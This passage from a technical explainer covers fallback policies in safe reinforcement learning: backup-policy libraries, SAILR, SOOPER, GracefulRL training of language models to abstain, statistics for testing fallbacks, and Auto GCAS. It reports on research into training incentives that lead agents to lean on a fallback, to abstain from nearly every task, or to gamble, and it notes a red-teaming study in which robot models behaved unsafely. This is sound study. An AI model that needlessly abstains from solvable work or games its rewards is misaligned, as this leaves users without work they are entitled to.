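If every policy in the library is a backup policy that meets the paper's conditions, and neither the machine's dynamics nor the constraints change, the agent always has a safe action. The selected policy's margin stays positive, so that policy is still available at the next step. For other libraries, the paper proves a weaker result. If some policy would clear every obstacle by half a metre, any library policy whose path always stays less than half a metre from that policy's path also avoids the obstacles for the length of the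 simulation.

#### What the simulations found

In one simulation, a delivery robot shares a hospital corridor with 50 moving people. Stretchers that fill the corridor approach at 3 m/s, and the robot can't go faster than 2.85 m/s. Stopping leaves it in the way and retreating only delays the collision, so it has to enter a side room. With a library of fallbacks that included entering nearby rooms, the robot reached its destination in 86% of 100 tests and collided or ran out of permitted actions in 12%. The best method with a single fallback, which was to retrace the robot's route, succeeded in 14%.

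That comparison mostly shows that going into a room is a better fallback here than backing away. A more informative comparison uses the same library but selects the policy that changes the task policy's action least. This selection rule succeeded in only 1% of tests. According to the paper, it tended to let the robot continue along the corridor until there was too little time or space to escape, which is another form of late intervention.

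In a second simulation, a car travelling at 10 m/s meets obstacles on a patch of black ice. It learns how slippery the road is only when it reaches the ice.

| Method | Fallbacks | Failures in 100 tests | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | Brake | 78 | 0.2 ms |
| Best method with one fallback | Change to the right lane | 14 | 4.0 ms |
| Library, smallest change to the action | Brake, change lanes either way, continue | 34 | 19.4 ms |
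| Library, largest range of actions | Brake, change lanes either way, continue | 0 | 5.9 ms |

Braking was proven to be a safe fallback on the dry road, but the proof did not apply on the ice. An older method with several backup policies also had no failures, but it took 494 milliseconds per decision.

In simulated quadrotor flights in a warehouse, increasing the number of escape directions from four to 64 reduced failures from 8 in 100 flights to none. The time per decision rose only from 13 to 23 milliseconds, since a computer can simulate the escape policies in parallel. With no failures in 100 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The method also ran on a real rover among three pedestrians and on a real quadrotor with virtual moving obstacles.

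### Preserving a controller's ability to reach its goal

An agent may switch safely and still never finish its task, like the turbine that stayed loud forever. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses this with a rule for switching between a trained task policy and a fallback. The fallback is a conventional controller known to bring the machine to a goal, such as holding a pendulum upright, and keep it there. The rule preserves this property while letting the task policy act some of the time. It doesn't prevent violations on the way to the goal, so it wouldn't protect a turbine from fatal humming.

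The rule uses the critic, a neural network trained alongside the task policy that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state. The wrapper stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step:

1. If the machine has reached the goal, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the reference value by at least ν, the task policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference value.
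3. Otherwise, the task policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts the rest of the time.

The critic's estimate has an upper limit, and each use of the second rule raises the reference value by at least ν, so the rule can be used only a finite number of times. The probabilities in the third rule shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so the task policy also acts by chance only a finite number of times. After the task policy's last action, the fallback stays in control and brings the machine to the goal, provided it can do so from every state in which the task policy might leave the machine.

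The proof doesn't guarantee that the machine arrives soon. In the pendulum experiment, ν is about 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit is 0. If the first estimate were −100, the second rule could let the task policy act up to about 6,450 times, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. Malaniya and colleagues bound the probability of arriving by a given time under further assumptions, but they don't calculate these bounds in their experiments.

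They tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, using task policies from different stages of training. The table gives the average reward for the pendulum and the share of 100 trials that ended at the goal. The percentages in the first column are the minimum share of steps the third rule is set to give the task policy, before taking the goal into account.

| Control | Reward, poorly trained policy | At goal | Reward, well-trained policy | At goal |
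|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Wrapper, 0% | −372 | 100% | −215 | 100% |
| Wrapper, 10% | −376 | 100% | −203 | 100% |
| Wrapper, 50% | −675 | 72% | −220 | 100% |
| Wrapper, 95% | −1,051 | 2% | −306 | 84% |
| Task policy only | −1,096 | 0% | −341 | 77% |

With the well-trained policy and a setting of 10%, the wrapper did better than either policy alone. With the poorly trained policy and a setting of 95%, the wrapper almost never reached the goal in time, although the same proof covers both settings.

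Reaching the goal doesn't guarantee a high reward, either. In a task where an underwater vehicle must avoid a contaminated zone, the 10% setting with a poorly trained policy reached the goal in every trial, but its average reward was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. A designer could add a safety check after the wrapper to keep the vehicle out of the zone. But if that check often overrode the goal-reaching controller, the vehicle might never arrive, and the designer would need a new proof for the combination.

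## Training an agent that has a fallback

When a fallback intervenes, its action replaces the agent's and produces the reward and next state. The designer has to decide whether the agent should associate these results with the fallback's action or with the action the agent chose. This decision affects whether the agent learns to avoid situations where it needs the fallback.

When the gas turbine was at fuel 0.9 and humming 0.58, the safety check blocked the task policy's third "keep" action, and the fallback lowered the fuel instead. By the turbine's equations, lowering the fuel earns a reward of 2.86, while keeping it constant would have earned 3.21 but led into a trap state.

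### Which action to record

A learning agent stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill in this record after an intervention. The table shows all four for the turbine, using an example penalty of 1.

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | Keep | 2.86 |
| Chosen action with a penalty | Keep | 1.86 |
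| Executed action | Lower | 2.86 |
| Both, as two separate records | Keep, and lower | 1.86, and 2.86 |

Recording the chosen action treats the safety check as part of the machine. "Keep" and "lower" then have the same effect in this state, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. This does no harm while the check is running, but if somebody removes it, the agent may well keep the fuel constant. A penalty makes "lower" the better choice. Without one, the agent may come to rely on the fallback, as Peng and colleagues' driving agent did.

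Recording the executed action gives the agent correct information about lowering the fuel but none about "keep". If the agent initially overestimated the value of "keep", it may continue to propose it. Recording both actions corrects this.

Training on the executed action also causes problems for on-policy algorithms, which assume the data come from the current policy. If the task policy would have lowered the fuel only 1% of the time, an update that treats "lower" as that policy's action can move the policy in the wrong direction. Off-policy algorithms don't have this problem because they can learn from another policy's actions.

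Masking avoids the question when the agent picks from a list of separate actions, because the chosen action is then always the executed one.

### What the benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues compared these records on their simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Replacing unsafe actions did better on average than correcting or masking them, and it also needed the fewest interventions.

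Adding a penalty to the chosen action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the program replaced unsafe actions or corrected them, and a constant penalty was enough. These agents also earned more reward on average than agents trained without any safety mechanism, which kept breaking the safety limits after training converged.

Recording the executed action, alone or as one of two records, improved results when the program corrected actions but worsened them when it replaced actions. The researchers explain that replacement usually changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The effect was strongest with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm. The researchers recommend using a penalty where possible and recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

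These results apply only indirectly to a fixed fallback, because the main comparison replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one. Random replacement makes the agent try many safe actions instead of repeating the same one, as it would with a fixed fallback. However, Krasowski and colleagues write that a fixed fallback with a penalty was among their best methods. They also report that Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that a fixed fallback did better than random replacement in work on energy systems.

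The size of the penalty may need more careful choice in other tasks. If it is too small, the agent can benefit from relying on the fallback. If it is too large, an agent that still makes occasional mistakes may avoid every state where the check might refuse an action, which for the turbine would mean staying at low fuel. The benchmark paper is also a few years old and calls for tests on more complex tasks.

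### Ending the episode at an intervention

Another approach is to end the episode in the training data when the fallback intervenes, with a poor final reward, even though the real machine carries on under the fallback. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use this approach in their SAILR algorithm, presented in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

Ordinary rewards in SAILR lie between 0 and 1, and an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1, so the agent also loses all later rewards. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for this modified problem never triggers an intervention, provided every state with a refused action also has a permitted one. Without that condition, an agent might get a higher total reward by collecting high rewards on the way to a state where an intervention is unavoidable than by avoiding that state.

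SAILR compares two risks to determine when to intervene. The first is the risk of harm if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback. The second is the risk if it follows the fallback immediately. The fallback takes over if the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η. For example, if η is 1 percentage point and the fallback's risk is 2%, the agent can take an action with a risk of 2.5% but not one with a risk of 6%.

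In a state where even the fallback has a 90% risk, SAILR allows an action with the same risk, because the fallback would be no safer. A rule that refused every action above a fixed risk would switch to the fallback in that state for no benefit. SAILR's fallback needs to be safe only from the states where episodes start, and it doesn't have to earn any reward.

#### Running the agent without its fallback

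The trained agent should also be safe without the fallback. This matters if the fallback is available only during training, for example because it needs a large computer. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as standard methods, and that its final policies could run safely on their own.

Their theorem limits the risk of the trained policy, running alone, to

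fallback's risk from the start + η/(1 − γ) + ε,

if the risk estimates are sound. Here γ is the discount on later rewards and ε is how far the policy's total reward in the modified problem falls short of the best possible. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.0001 adds 1 percentage point to the risk. A threshold of 0.01 adds 100 points, so the theorem then guarantees nothing.

The last term is even harder to keep small. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can be as high as 100. An agent within 0.5 of the best possible total would normally count as excellent, but that gap adds 50 percentage points to the limit. The limit during training doesn't include ε, because the fallback can still correct the agent's mistakes.

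The agent may also miss the best policy if that policy uses actions that SAILR blocks, because the agent never learns how good those actions are. Wagener and colleagues show that the lost reward is at most 2/(1 − γ) times a weighted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, plus ε. With γ = 0.99, a weighted probability of 1% could mean losing 2 out of a possible 100. The agent can reduce this loss by using new data to improve its risk estimates, so that SAILR blocks fewer harmless actions.

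### Spending a safety budget

SAILR gives every intervention the same final reward, even if the fallback would have done the task well. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, instead uses the expected reward of its fallback, a conservative policy. It decides when to intervene by tracking a safety budget.

The budget *d* limits the total expected cost of an episode, with later costs discounted. At step *t*, the agent may take action *a* in state *s* only if

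cost so far + γ^*t* × *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *d*.

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the fallback. It includes a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger where the agent's model of the machine is based on little data.

Suppose each loud step of the turbine has a cost of 1, the budget is 10, and the agent has used 6 by step 20. With γ = 0.99, costs from this point on count for about 0.82 of their full value. The agent is considering two actions with the same predicted cost.

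| | Predicted cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total with cost so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 3 | 1.5 | 9.7 | Accept |
| Unfamiliar action | 3 | 2.5 | 10.5 | Use the fallback |
| Unfamiliar action, after more data | 3 | 1 | 9.3 | Accept |

After each accepted action, the agent can still switch to the fallback and expect to stay within the budget. As the model improves, the charge falls and the agent can try more actions. But the budget applies to the average over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed 10. The designer would need a stricter limit for a turbine that one bad episode could destroy. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

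The theorem requires a very large penalty for uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, four state variables and plausible values for the other constants (a noise level of 0.1, a confidence factor of 2 and a maximum cost of 1), the penalty is about 5,900 units of cost per unit of uncertainty. Even if the model's uncertainty about the next state were only 0.001, every step would add about 6 units, which would soon use up the budget of 10. An agent that followed the theorem exactly could therefore spend a long time using only its fallback.

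#### What the fallback is worth

The agent trains in episodes simulated by its learned model. If an action would trigger the fallback on the real machine, the episode ends. The agent then receives the lowest total reward that the fallback would earn from there under any model consistent with the data.

The turbine example shows why this can be better than a fixed penalty. In its resting cycle, the fallback earns about 0.73 per step, or a discounted total of about 72 with γ = 0.99. The best policy earns about 117. If the agent has a safe way to continue that earns 100, it learns to avoid the fallback under either method. If its only alternative earns 20, it still learns to avoid the fallback when the final reward is −1, but with SOOPER it learns to let the fallback take over.

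During training, SOOPER also rewards the agent for visiting states where the model is uncertain, although the same uncertainty makes an action less likely to pass the safety check. The agent therefore collects data near the limit of what the check permits, where the data are most likely to make new actions available. Several earlier methods instead explored without regard to the task before learning to do it well.

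### Why the fallback's safety margin matters

Theorists measure learning by regret, the reward an agent loses over all its episodes compared with the best policy that stays within the budget. An agent with a fallback whose average cost is below the budget can be safe from the first episode, while an agent with no known safe policy may have to exceed the budget before it learns to stay within it. The fallback's safety margin, the difference between the budget and the fallback's average cost, affects how quickly the agent can learn.

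A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the budget is 10 and the fallback costs 6 per episode, so the margin is 4. Another policy is better and actually costs just under 10, but the agent's data show only that it costs no more than 11. The agent can't run this policy every time. It can, however, choose between the two policies at random before each episode, using the fallback with probability α. In the worst case, the expected cost is then

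11 × (1 − α) + 6 × α,

which stays within the budget if α is at least 20%. If the fallback costs 9.5, the margin is only 0.5 and α has to be at least 67%. If using the fallback loses 30 units of reward, the average loss per episode is 6 in the first case and 20 in the second. With no margin, the agent could never use the better policy while any uncertainty about the budget remained.

More generally, if the cost might exceed the budget by *u* and the margin is *m*, then

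α = *u*/(*u* + *m*).

As the agent collects data, *u* usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* episodes. The total loss over *N* episodes then grows roughly in proportion to √*N*/*m*. Once *u* is small compared with *m*, halving the fallback's margin therefore about doubles this part of the regret.

SOOPER switches to the fallback partway through an episode instead of choosing at random beforehand, but it needs a margin for the same reason. If the fallback's expected cost is 9.5 and the budget is 10, only 0.5 is left for the task policy's extra cost and the penalty for uncertainty.

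#### The regret bound

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that its total regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √*N*,

ignoring constants. Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the machine's behaviour from that many episodes. If Γ stayed the same, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. But Γ also grows with *N*, and if it grows as fast as *N*^(1/7), the bound on the average loss stops falling. The result is therefore useful mainly for machines whose behaviour is smooth enough to learn from relatively little data.

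The proof splits the regret into two parts. One is the loss from not yet having found the best policy in the simulated problem. The other is the loss from interventions that would stop even the best policy because the agent isn't yet sure it is safe. Both shrink as the model improves. Many earlier results covered only the final policy, so an agent could perform arbitrarily badly during training and still satisfy them. Wendl and colleagues say that a method by Bura and colleagues (2022) also combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about safety, but is limited to small problems with discrete states.

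The proof requires a suitable fallback and assumes that random disturbances are independent and normally distributed. The machine's behaviour, the rewards and the costs must change gradually, with known limits on how fast. The machine's true behaviour must lie within the agent's range of plausible behaviours, and the best policy must cost strictly less than the budget.

#### Simulations and a racing car

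The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, starting from a fallback they had trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the safety limits throughout training in all five. They also tested SAILR and two standard methods from the same fallback. Whenever one of these methods also stayed within the limits, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. SOOPER also worked when the agent received only small greyscale images, and when the fallback was trained on 2 million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

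Wendl and colleagues then trained the agent on a real remote-controlled racing car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The fallback came from a physics-based simulator of the car. In five repetitions, the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final reward was about twice the fallback's.

SOOPER's safety proof doesn't apply to the car, which had delays in its controls and position measurements that the theorem doesn't cover. The practical version of SOOPER also estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, with no guarantee that the truth lies within their range. The experiment is still good evidence that the method can work under these conditions.

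### Setting a price on the fallback

Some agents have to decide for themselves when to use the fallback. A language model can say it doesn't know the answer, undo its changes to a database, or pass the task to another model, but often no safety check can determine when it should. Its training then has to make the fallback worth choosing at the right times.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and *c* for using the fallback, where *c* is between 0 and 1. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its average reward is

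*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The fallback earns a reward of *c*, so an attempt has a higher expected reward only if its probability of success, *p*, is greater than *c*. With *c* = 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth making. With *c* = 0.8, the agent should attempt only tasks on which it has more than an 80% chance of success.

The designer can choose *c* by deciding how bad an error is relative to how good a success is. Compared with using the fallback, a success gains 1 − *c* and an error loses *c*, so at *c* = 0.8 an error is four times as bad as a success is good. If corrupting a database does 99 times as much harm as completing a task does good, *c* should be 0.99.

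#### Always or never using the fallback

The rule works for an agent whose abilities are fixed, but an agent in training starts with a low chance of success that rises only with practice. Suppose a model can solve 10% of its tasks at first and could learn to solve 70%. With *c* = 0.4, the fallback has a higher expected reward than an attempt on most tasks at the start, so the model may stop attempting them and never improve. With *c* = 0.05, an attempt nearly always has the higher expected reward, so the model may stop using the fallback, even on tasks it will never be able to solve.

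Arora and colleagues found both failures in a simulated maze. The agent could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or take an easy passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of steps counted as an error. The results below are for RLOO, a standard training method.

| Reward for the safe square | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The agent almost stopped using the safe square and made many errors |
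| 0.2 | It sometimes reached the goal, but progress soon stopped and it mostly used the safe square |
| 0.3 or more | It always went to the safe square |

The agent's initial success rate was close to 0.2, so only a reward close to that rate gave useful behaviour. Arora and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward during training to stay at or below the current success rate. This worked better in the maze, but language models trained on mathematics eventually stopped using the fallback. The larger model used it for about 30% of its answers at one point, but for fewer than 0.5% from around step 850.

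#### Why the agent gets stuck

These training methods follow the policy gradient, which measures how a small change in the policy would affect the average reward. The gradient shrinks when the agent nearly always does the same thing. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has few successes to learn from, and each adds little to the average. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient is at most a constant times 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability of the most common outcome.

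Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error).

The first term uses a logarithm, so doubling the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth as much in that term as doubling it from 10% to 20%. The next table shows how strongly each of the two methods raises the score for success, calculated from the formulas for an agent with three adjustable scores, one for each outcome, and *c* = 0.4.

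| Fallback | Success | Error | Average reward | Logarithmic objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0006 | 0.60 |

In practice, the agent has to estimate these chances by attempting each task several times. Suppose 32 attempts produce 1 success, 27 uses of the fallback and 4 errors. With *c* = 0.4, GracefulRL gives the success 43 times the weight of one use of the fallback, before a small adjustment that reduces random variation. With 20 successes and 8 uses of the fallback, each success gets only about 3 times the weight.

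If none of the 32 attempts succeeds, there is no success to give extra weight to. The proof doesn't cover this problem because it uses exact probabilities instead of samples. In the maze with *c* = 0.8, agents trained with 16 or 32 attempts at a time still ended up always using the fallback, while those trained with 64 attempts kept some successes.

The logarithm also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose the agent can't improve its chance *p* on a task and decides only how often to attempt it. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that it should always attempt the task if *p* is at least *c*, as before. Otherwise, it should attempt the task with probability

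(1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*).

With *c* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.1, the agent attempts the task 67% of the time, whereas an agent maximising average reward would never attempt it. These attempts give the agent practice during training, but it also keeps taking risks that aren't worthwhile under the original rewards.

#### Mathematics problems and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After each problem, they added an instruction about how cautious to be, and each instruction had its own value of *c*. They tested the model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. With the instruction to always attempt an answer (*c* = 0), 79.1% of its answers were wrong. With the most cautious instruction (*c* = 0.8), it was wrong 8.9% of the time, and its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower.

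Under the first instruction, the model was right 20.9% of the time if it always answered. Under the cautious instruction, it was right on 17.8% of problems and said that it didn't know on 73.3%. About two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, compared with a fifth before. This is a large improvement, but a model that answered only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right would have done better. The logarithmic objective may be part of the reason, since it encourages some attempts below that threshold. The model may also have misjudged its chances.

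The cautious behaviour partly carried over to other subjects. On a test with many unanswerable questions from areas such as history and medicine, the model's score for declining at the right times rose from 0.47 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.68 at *c* = 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the game Minesweeper, another model with 4 billion parameters had to reveal every safe square without hitting a mine. Running out of turns without hitting one counted as using the fallback.

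| Training | *c* | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for the fallback | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With *c* = 0.5, rewarding the fallback both increased successes and reduced errors. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines leads a model to safer positions, from which it is easier to finish the board. The model trained without a reward for the fallback made more of its errors late in the game. By then it had less chance of finishing in time, and a safe move that didn't help it finish earned nothing, so it had an incentive to gamble.

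In these tests, the fallback was harmless because, under the rules, a model that says it doesn't know or a player who avoids every mine can't do damage. Arora and colleagues didn't test agents that edit code or carry out long tasks, where undoing a change can itself go wrong.

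## Testing a fallback before relying on it

Arora and colleagues' fallback was harmless under the rules of their tests, but on a real machine engineers have to show four things:

- The fallback avoids harm from every state in the set they claim for it.
- The safety check calls it while the machine is still in that set.
- It executes when called.
- The machine can wait in the state it reaches until somebody or something takes over.

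A failure of any one of the four conditions is enough to cause harm. The Cruise taxi, for example, pulled over as designed, but from a state in which pulling over wasn't safe. If each condition holds in 99% of cases and they fail independently, all four hold in only about 96%. Some tests should therefore run the whole sequence, including the wait for help, because a test that ends when a quadrotor starts to hover can't show whether its battery will last until someone arrives.

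In their survey of robots that handle objects, Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and they don't count success at the task as evidence of safety. A fallback usually needs both a proof and trials, because the real machine may differ from the model used in the proof, and trials cover only the states somebody tries.

### How many trials are enough

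If a fallback fails each trial with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it passes them all, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest *p* they can't rule out is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, since a fallback with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in 20.

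The last column of the table assumes that the machine calls its fallback once every two hours.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Average time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.3 years |

If a machine running day and night fails once every 200 hours, it will fail about once every eight days, and a fleet of 50 would have a failure about every four hours. To show that one machine will fail no more than once in ten years, engineers would need about 131,000 trials without a failure.

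If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so it takes about 470 trials to support the same 1% limit. If the engineers then repair the fallback, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different fallback. The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred stops on the same dry floor on one afternoon are little evidence of how the fallback will perform on a wet floor.

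### Testing from the states that matter

A long series of successful trials can mislead, as the rover example shows. Suppose the rover's brakes are 10% weaker than the engineers think, so it decelerates at 0.9 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², and the safety check leaves a 10-centimetre margin. An early task policy drives at 0.5 m/s. At that speed the weak brakes add only 1.4 centimetres to the stopping distance, and the rover stops short of the wall in all 300 trials. A better-trained task policy then drives at 2 m/s. The rover now needs 2.22 metres to stop, but the check allows only 2.1 metres, so it hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s every time.

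The task policy determines the states in which the fallback has to start, so engineers need to test the fallback from the states in which the current task policy will call it. They can record those states and start new trials from them. Retraining the task policy can change these states even if the fallback stays the same, so engineers can first limit the new policy to speeds and places where they have already tested the fallback, then widen the limits as results come in.

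An improving task policy can also make the fallback look worse. Suppose the fallback is called 100 times in 1,000 hours, and two of those calls come from hard states in which it fails half the time, so it fails once per 1,000 hours, or in 1% of calls. If the task policy learns to avoid 90 of the easy calls, the fallback still fails once per 1,000 hours, but now in 10% of calls. Engineers need to track both rates, because they use the rate per call to work out how many trials they need and the rate per hour to estimate how much harm to expect.

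### Faults that disable the fallback too

A single fault, called a common cause, can make the machine need its fallback and also stop the fallback from working. If a rover's range sensor fails, neither the task policy nor a fallback that steers away from obstacles can detect a wall. A crash stops both policies if they run on the same computer, and a network fault can cut off a vehicle from the remote operator it is calling.

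Suppose a sensor fault triggers the fallback once every 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails in 1% of trials with a working sensor. If the two failures were independent, they would occur together about once every 100,000 hours. If one sensor fault in ten also disables the fallback, they would occur together about once every 9,200 hours. Running more trials with a working sensor would not show which rate is correct.

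Giving the fallback its own sensor, computer and power supply makes it less likely to fail along with the main system, though two cameras of the same kind will both be useless in fog. A fallback that needs less equipment is often better. For example, a rover that brakes in a straight line as soon as a reading goes missing no longer needs the sensor. Some causes of shared failure lie outside the machine, like the power failure that sent many Waymo cars to their remote operators at once.

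### Three ways to look for failures

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and watch what the fallback does. They might unplug a sensor, freeze its last reading, delay a message by a second or restart a computer. A frozen reading is often a harder test than a missing one because readings keep arriving, as with the insulin pump, which makes the fault harder to notice. Faults can also occur while the fallback is running, for instance halfway through braking. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs, so engineers usually test most combinations in simulation and only those that look worst on the real machine.

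Calling the fallback at random moments shows whether it works when nobody has prepared for it. This can reveal parts that have failed through disuse, such as a seized valve. Suppose a brake fails silently about once in 10,000 hours. If engineers test it every 1,000 hours, a fault goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the brake is out of order about 5% of the time. Testing every 100 hours reduces this to 0.5%. However, most random calls come at ordinary moments rather than near the edge of the recoverable set, where real calls tend to happen. Each test also carries the fallback's own risks.

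An adversarial search looks directly for the conditions where the fallback starts to fail. A program varies the starting state, the disturbances and the timing of faults, keeps the variations that bring the simulated machine closest to harm, and varies those further. For the gas turbine, it could look for the smallest error in the humming equation that makes the fallback fail. After the first accepted "keep", when fuel is 0.9 and humming is 0.32, the turbine's equations show that the humming would have to grow about 10% faster per step than expected to cause a failure. After the second accepted "keep", when humming is 0.58, about 3% faster is enough.

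A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate. Its trials aren't a random sample of real calls, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply. Kojima and colleagues note that red-teaming, in which testers act as an opponent, is not yet common for robots that run on large pretrained models. In one study they describe, a program generated varied and difficult instructions, and leading models frequently failed or behaved unsafely.

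### Signs to watch in operation

Testing continues after the machine goes into use, because brakes wear, sensors drift and task policies change.

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The fallback takes over more often | The task policy or the surroundings have changed, or a sensor is drifting |
| Margins shrink, such as the distance left when the rover stops | The fallback is getting weaker, or the check is calling it later |
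| The machine stays in fallback for a long time | The condition for returning control is too strict, or nobody is answering its call |
| Control switches back and forth | The condition for returning control is too loose, or the task policy keeps proposing the same unsafe action |

A shrinking margin is an especially useful warning because it can appear before the fallback fails. If the rover used to stop 10 centimetres from the wall when braking from 2 m/s and now stops 6 centimetres away, its brakes have lost about 2% of their force, and a 5% loss would make it hit the wall.

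The intervention rate is noisier. A machine that calls its fallback 12 times on an average day will call it between 6 and 19 times on most days by chance alone. A count of 25 is worth investigating, and so is a sudden fall, which can mean that the safety check has stopped working.

### The system that pulls fighter aircraft up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a fallback used in fighter aircraft for more than a decade, takes control when an F-16 or F-35 is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has fainted in a hard turn. It protects human pilots, not a learning agent, but it works much like the safety checks described earlier. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto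 GCAS*. It then returns control to the pilot.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers ranked three principles. The system should first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't save anybody while it is off.

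To limit false activations, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The team used the results to set a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where pilots stop regarding a takeover as a nuisance and the last point from which the hardest possible pull-up just clears the ground. If the budget were 1.5 seconds, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s would cover 300 metres in that time, and the combined errors in its position, map and prediction would have to fit within that distance.

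In a test project in 2010, F-16s made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. If none of these recoveries failed, the 3/*n* rule would put the manoeuvre's failure rate below about 0.15% in the conditions the testers chose.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, officially credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*), while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Navy is to begin fitting the system to two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

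The count is good evidence that the system saves lives, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it includes only successes. Even if aircraft had needed the system only those 11 times, 11 successes out of 11 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. They would then trigger the system from states that the tests may not have covered, as a newly trained task policy would.

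A crash off Taiwan illustrates how one fault could both endanger a pilot and disable Auto GCAS. On 6 January 2026, an F-16 pilot reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. His aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor points out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system takes its data from the same computer, so it wouldn't have worked if that computer had failed. Investigators had not established the cause of the crash by July, according to *台F-16戰機今年初失事 台空軍被認定“重大違失”* (2026) from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

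### Guidance for learned controllers

Aviation engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for the combination of a monitor and a fallback, which is essentially the Simplex architecture. The standards body ASTM International has a standard practice, F3269, for using it in aircraft systems that contain complex functions. A learned controller is one such function.

NASA used this pattern to build a ground-collision avoidance system for other aircraft. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) draw on test flights of that system to propose how such systems could be approved for light aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored their work but hasn't adopted it as policy. The table lists the main limits they propose and the evidence each would need under the 3/*n* rule.

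| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour | Hours without the event to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary activation while cruising over mountains | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Failure to avoid the terrain | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| False activation that creates a danger, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| False activation that creates a danger, en route | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

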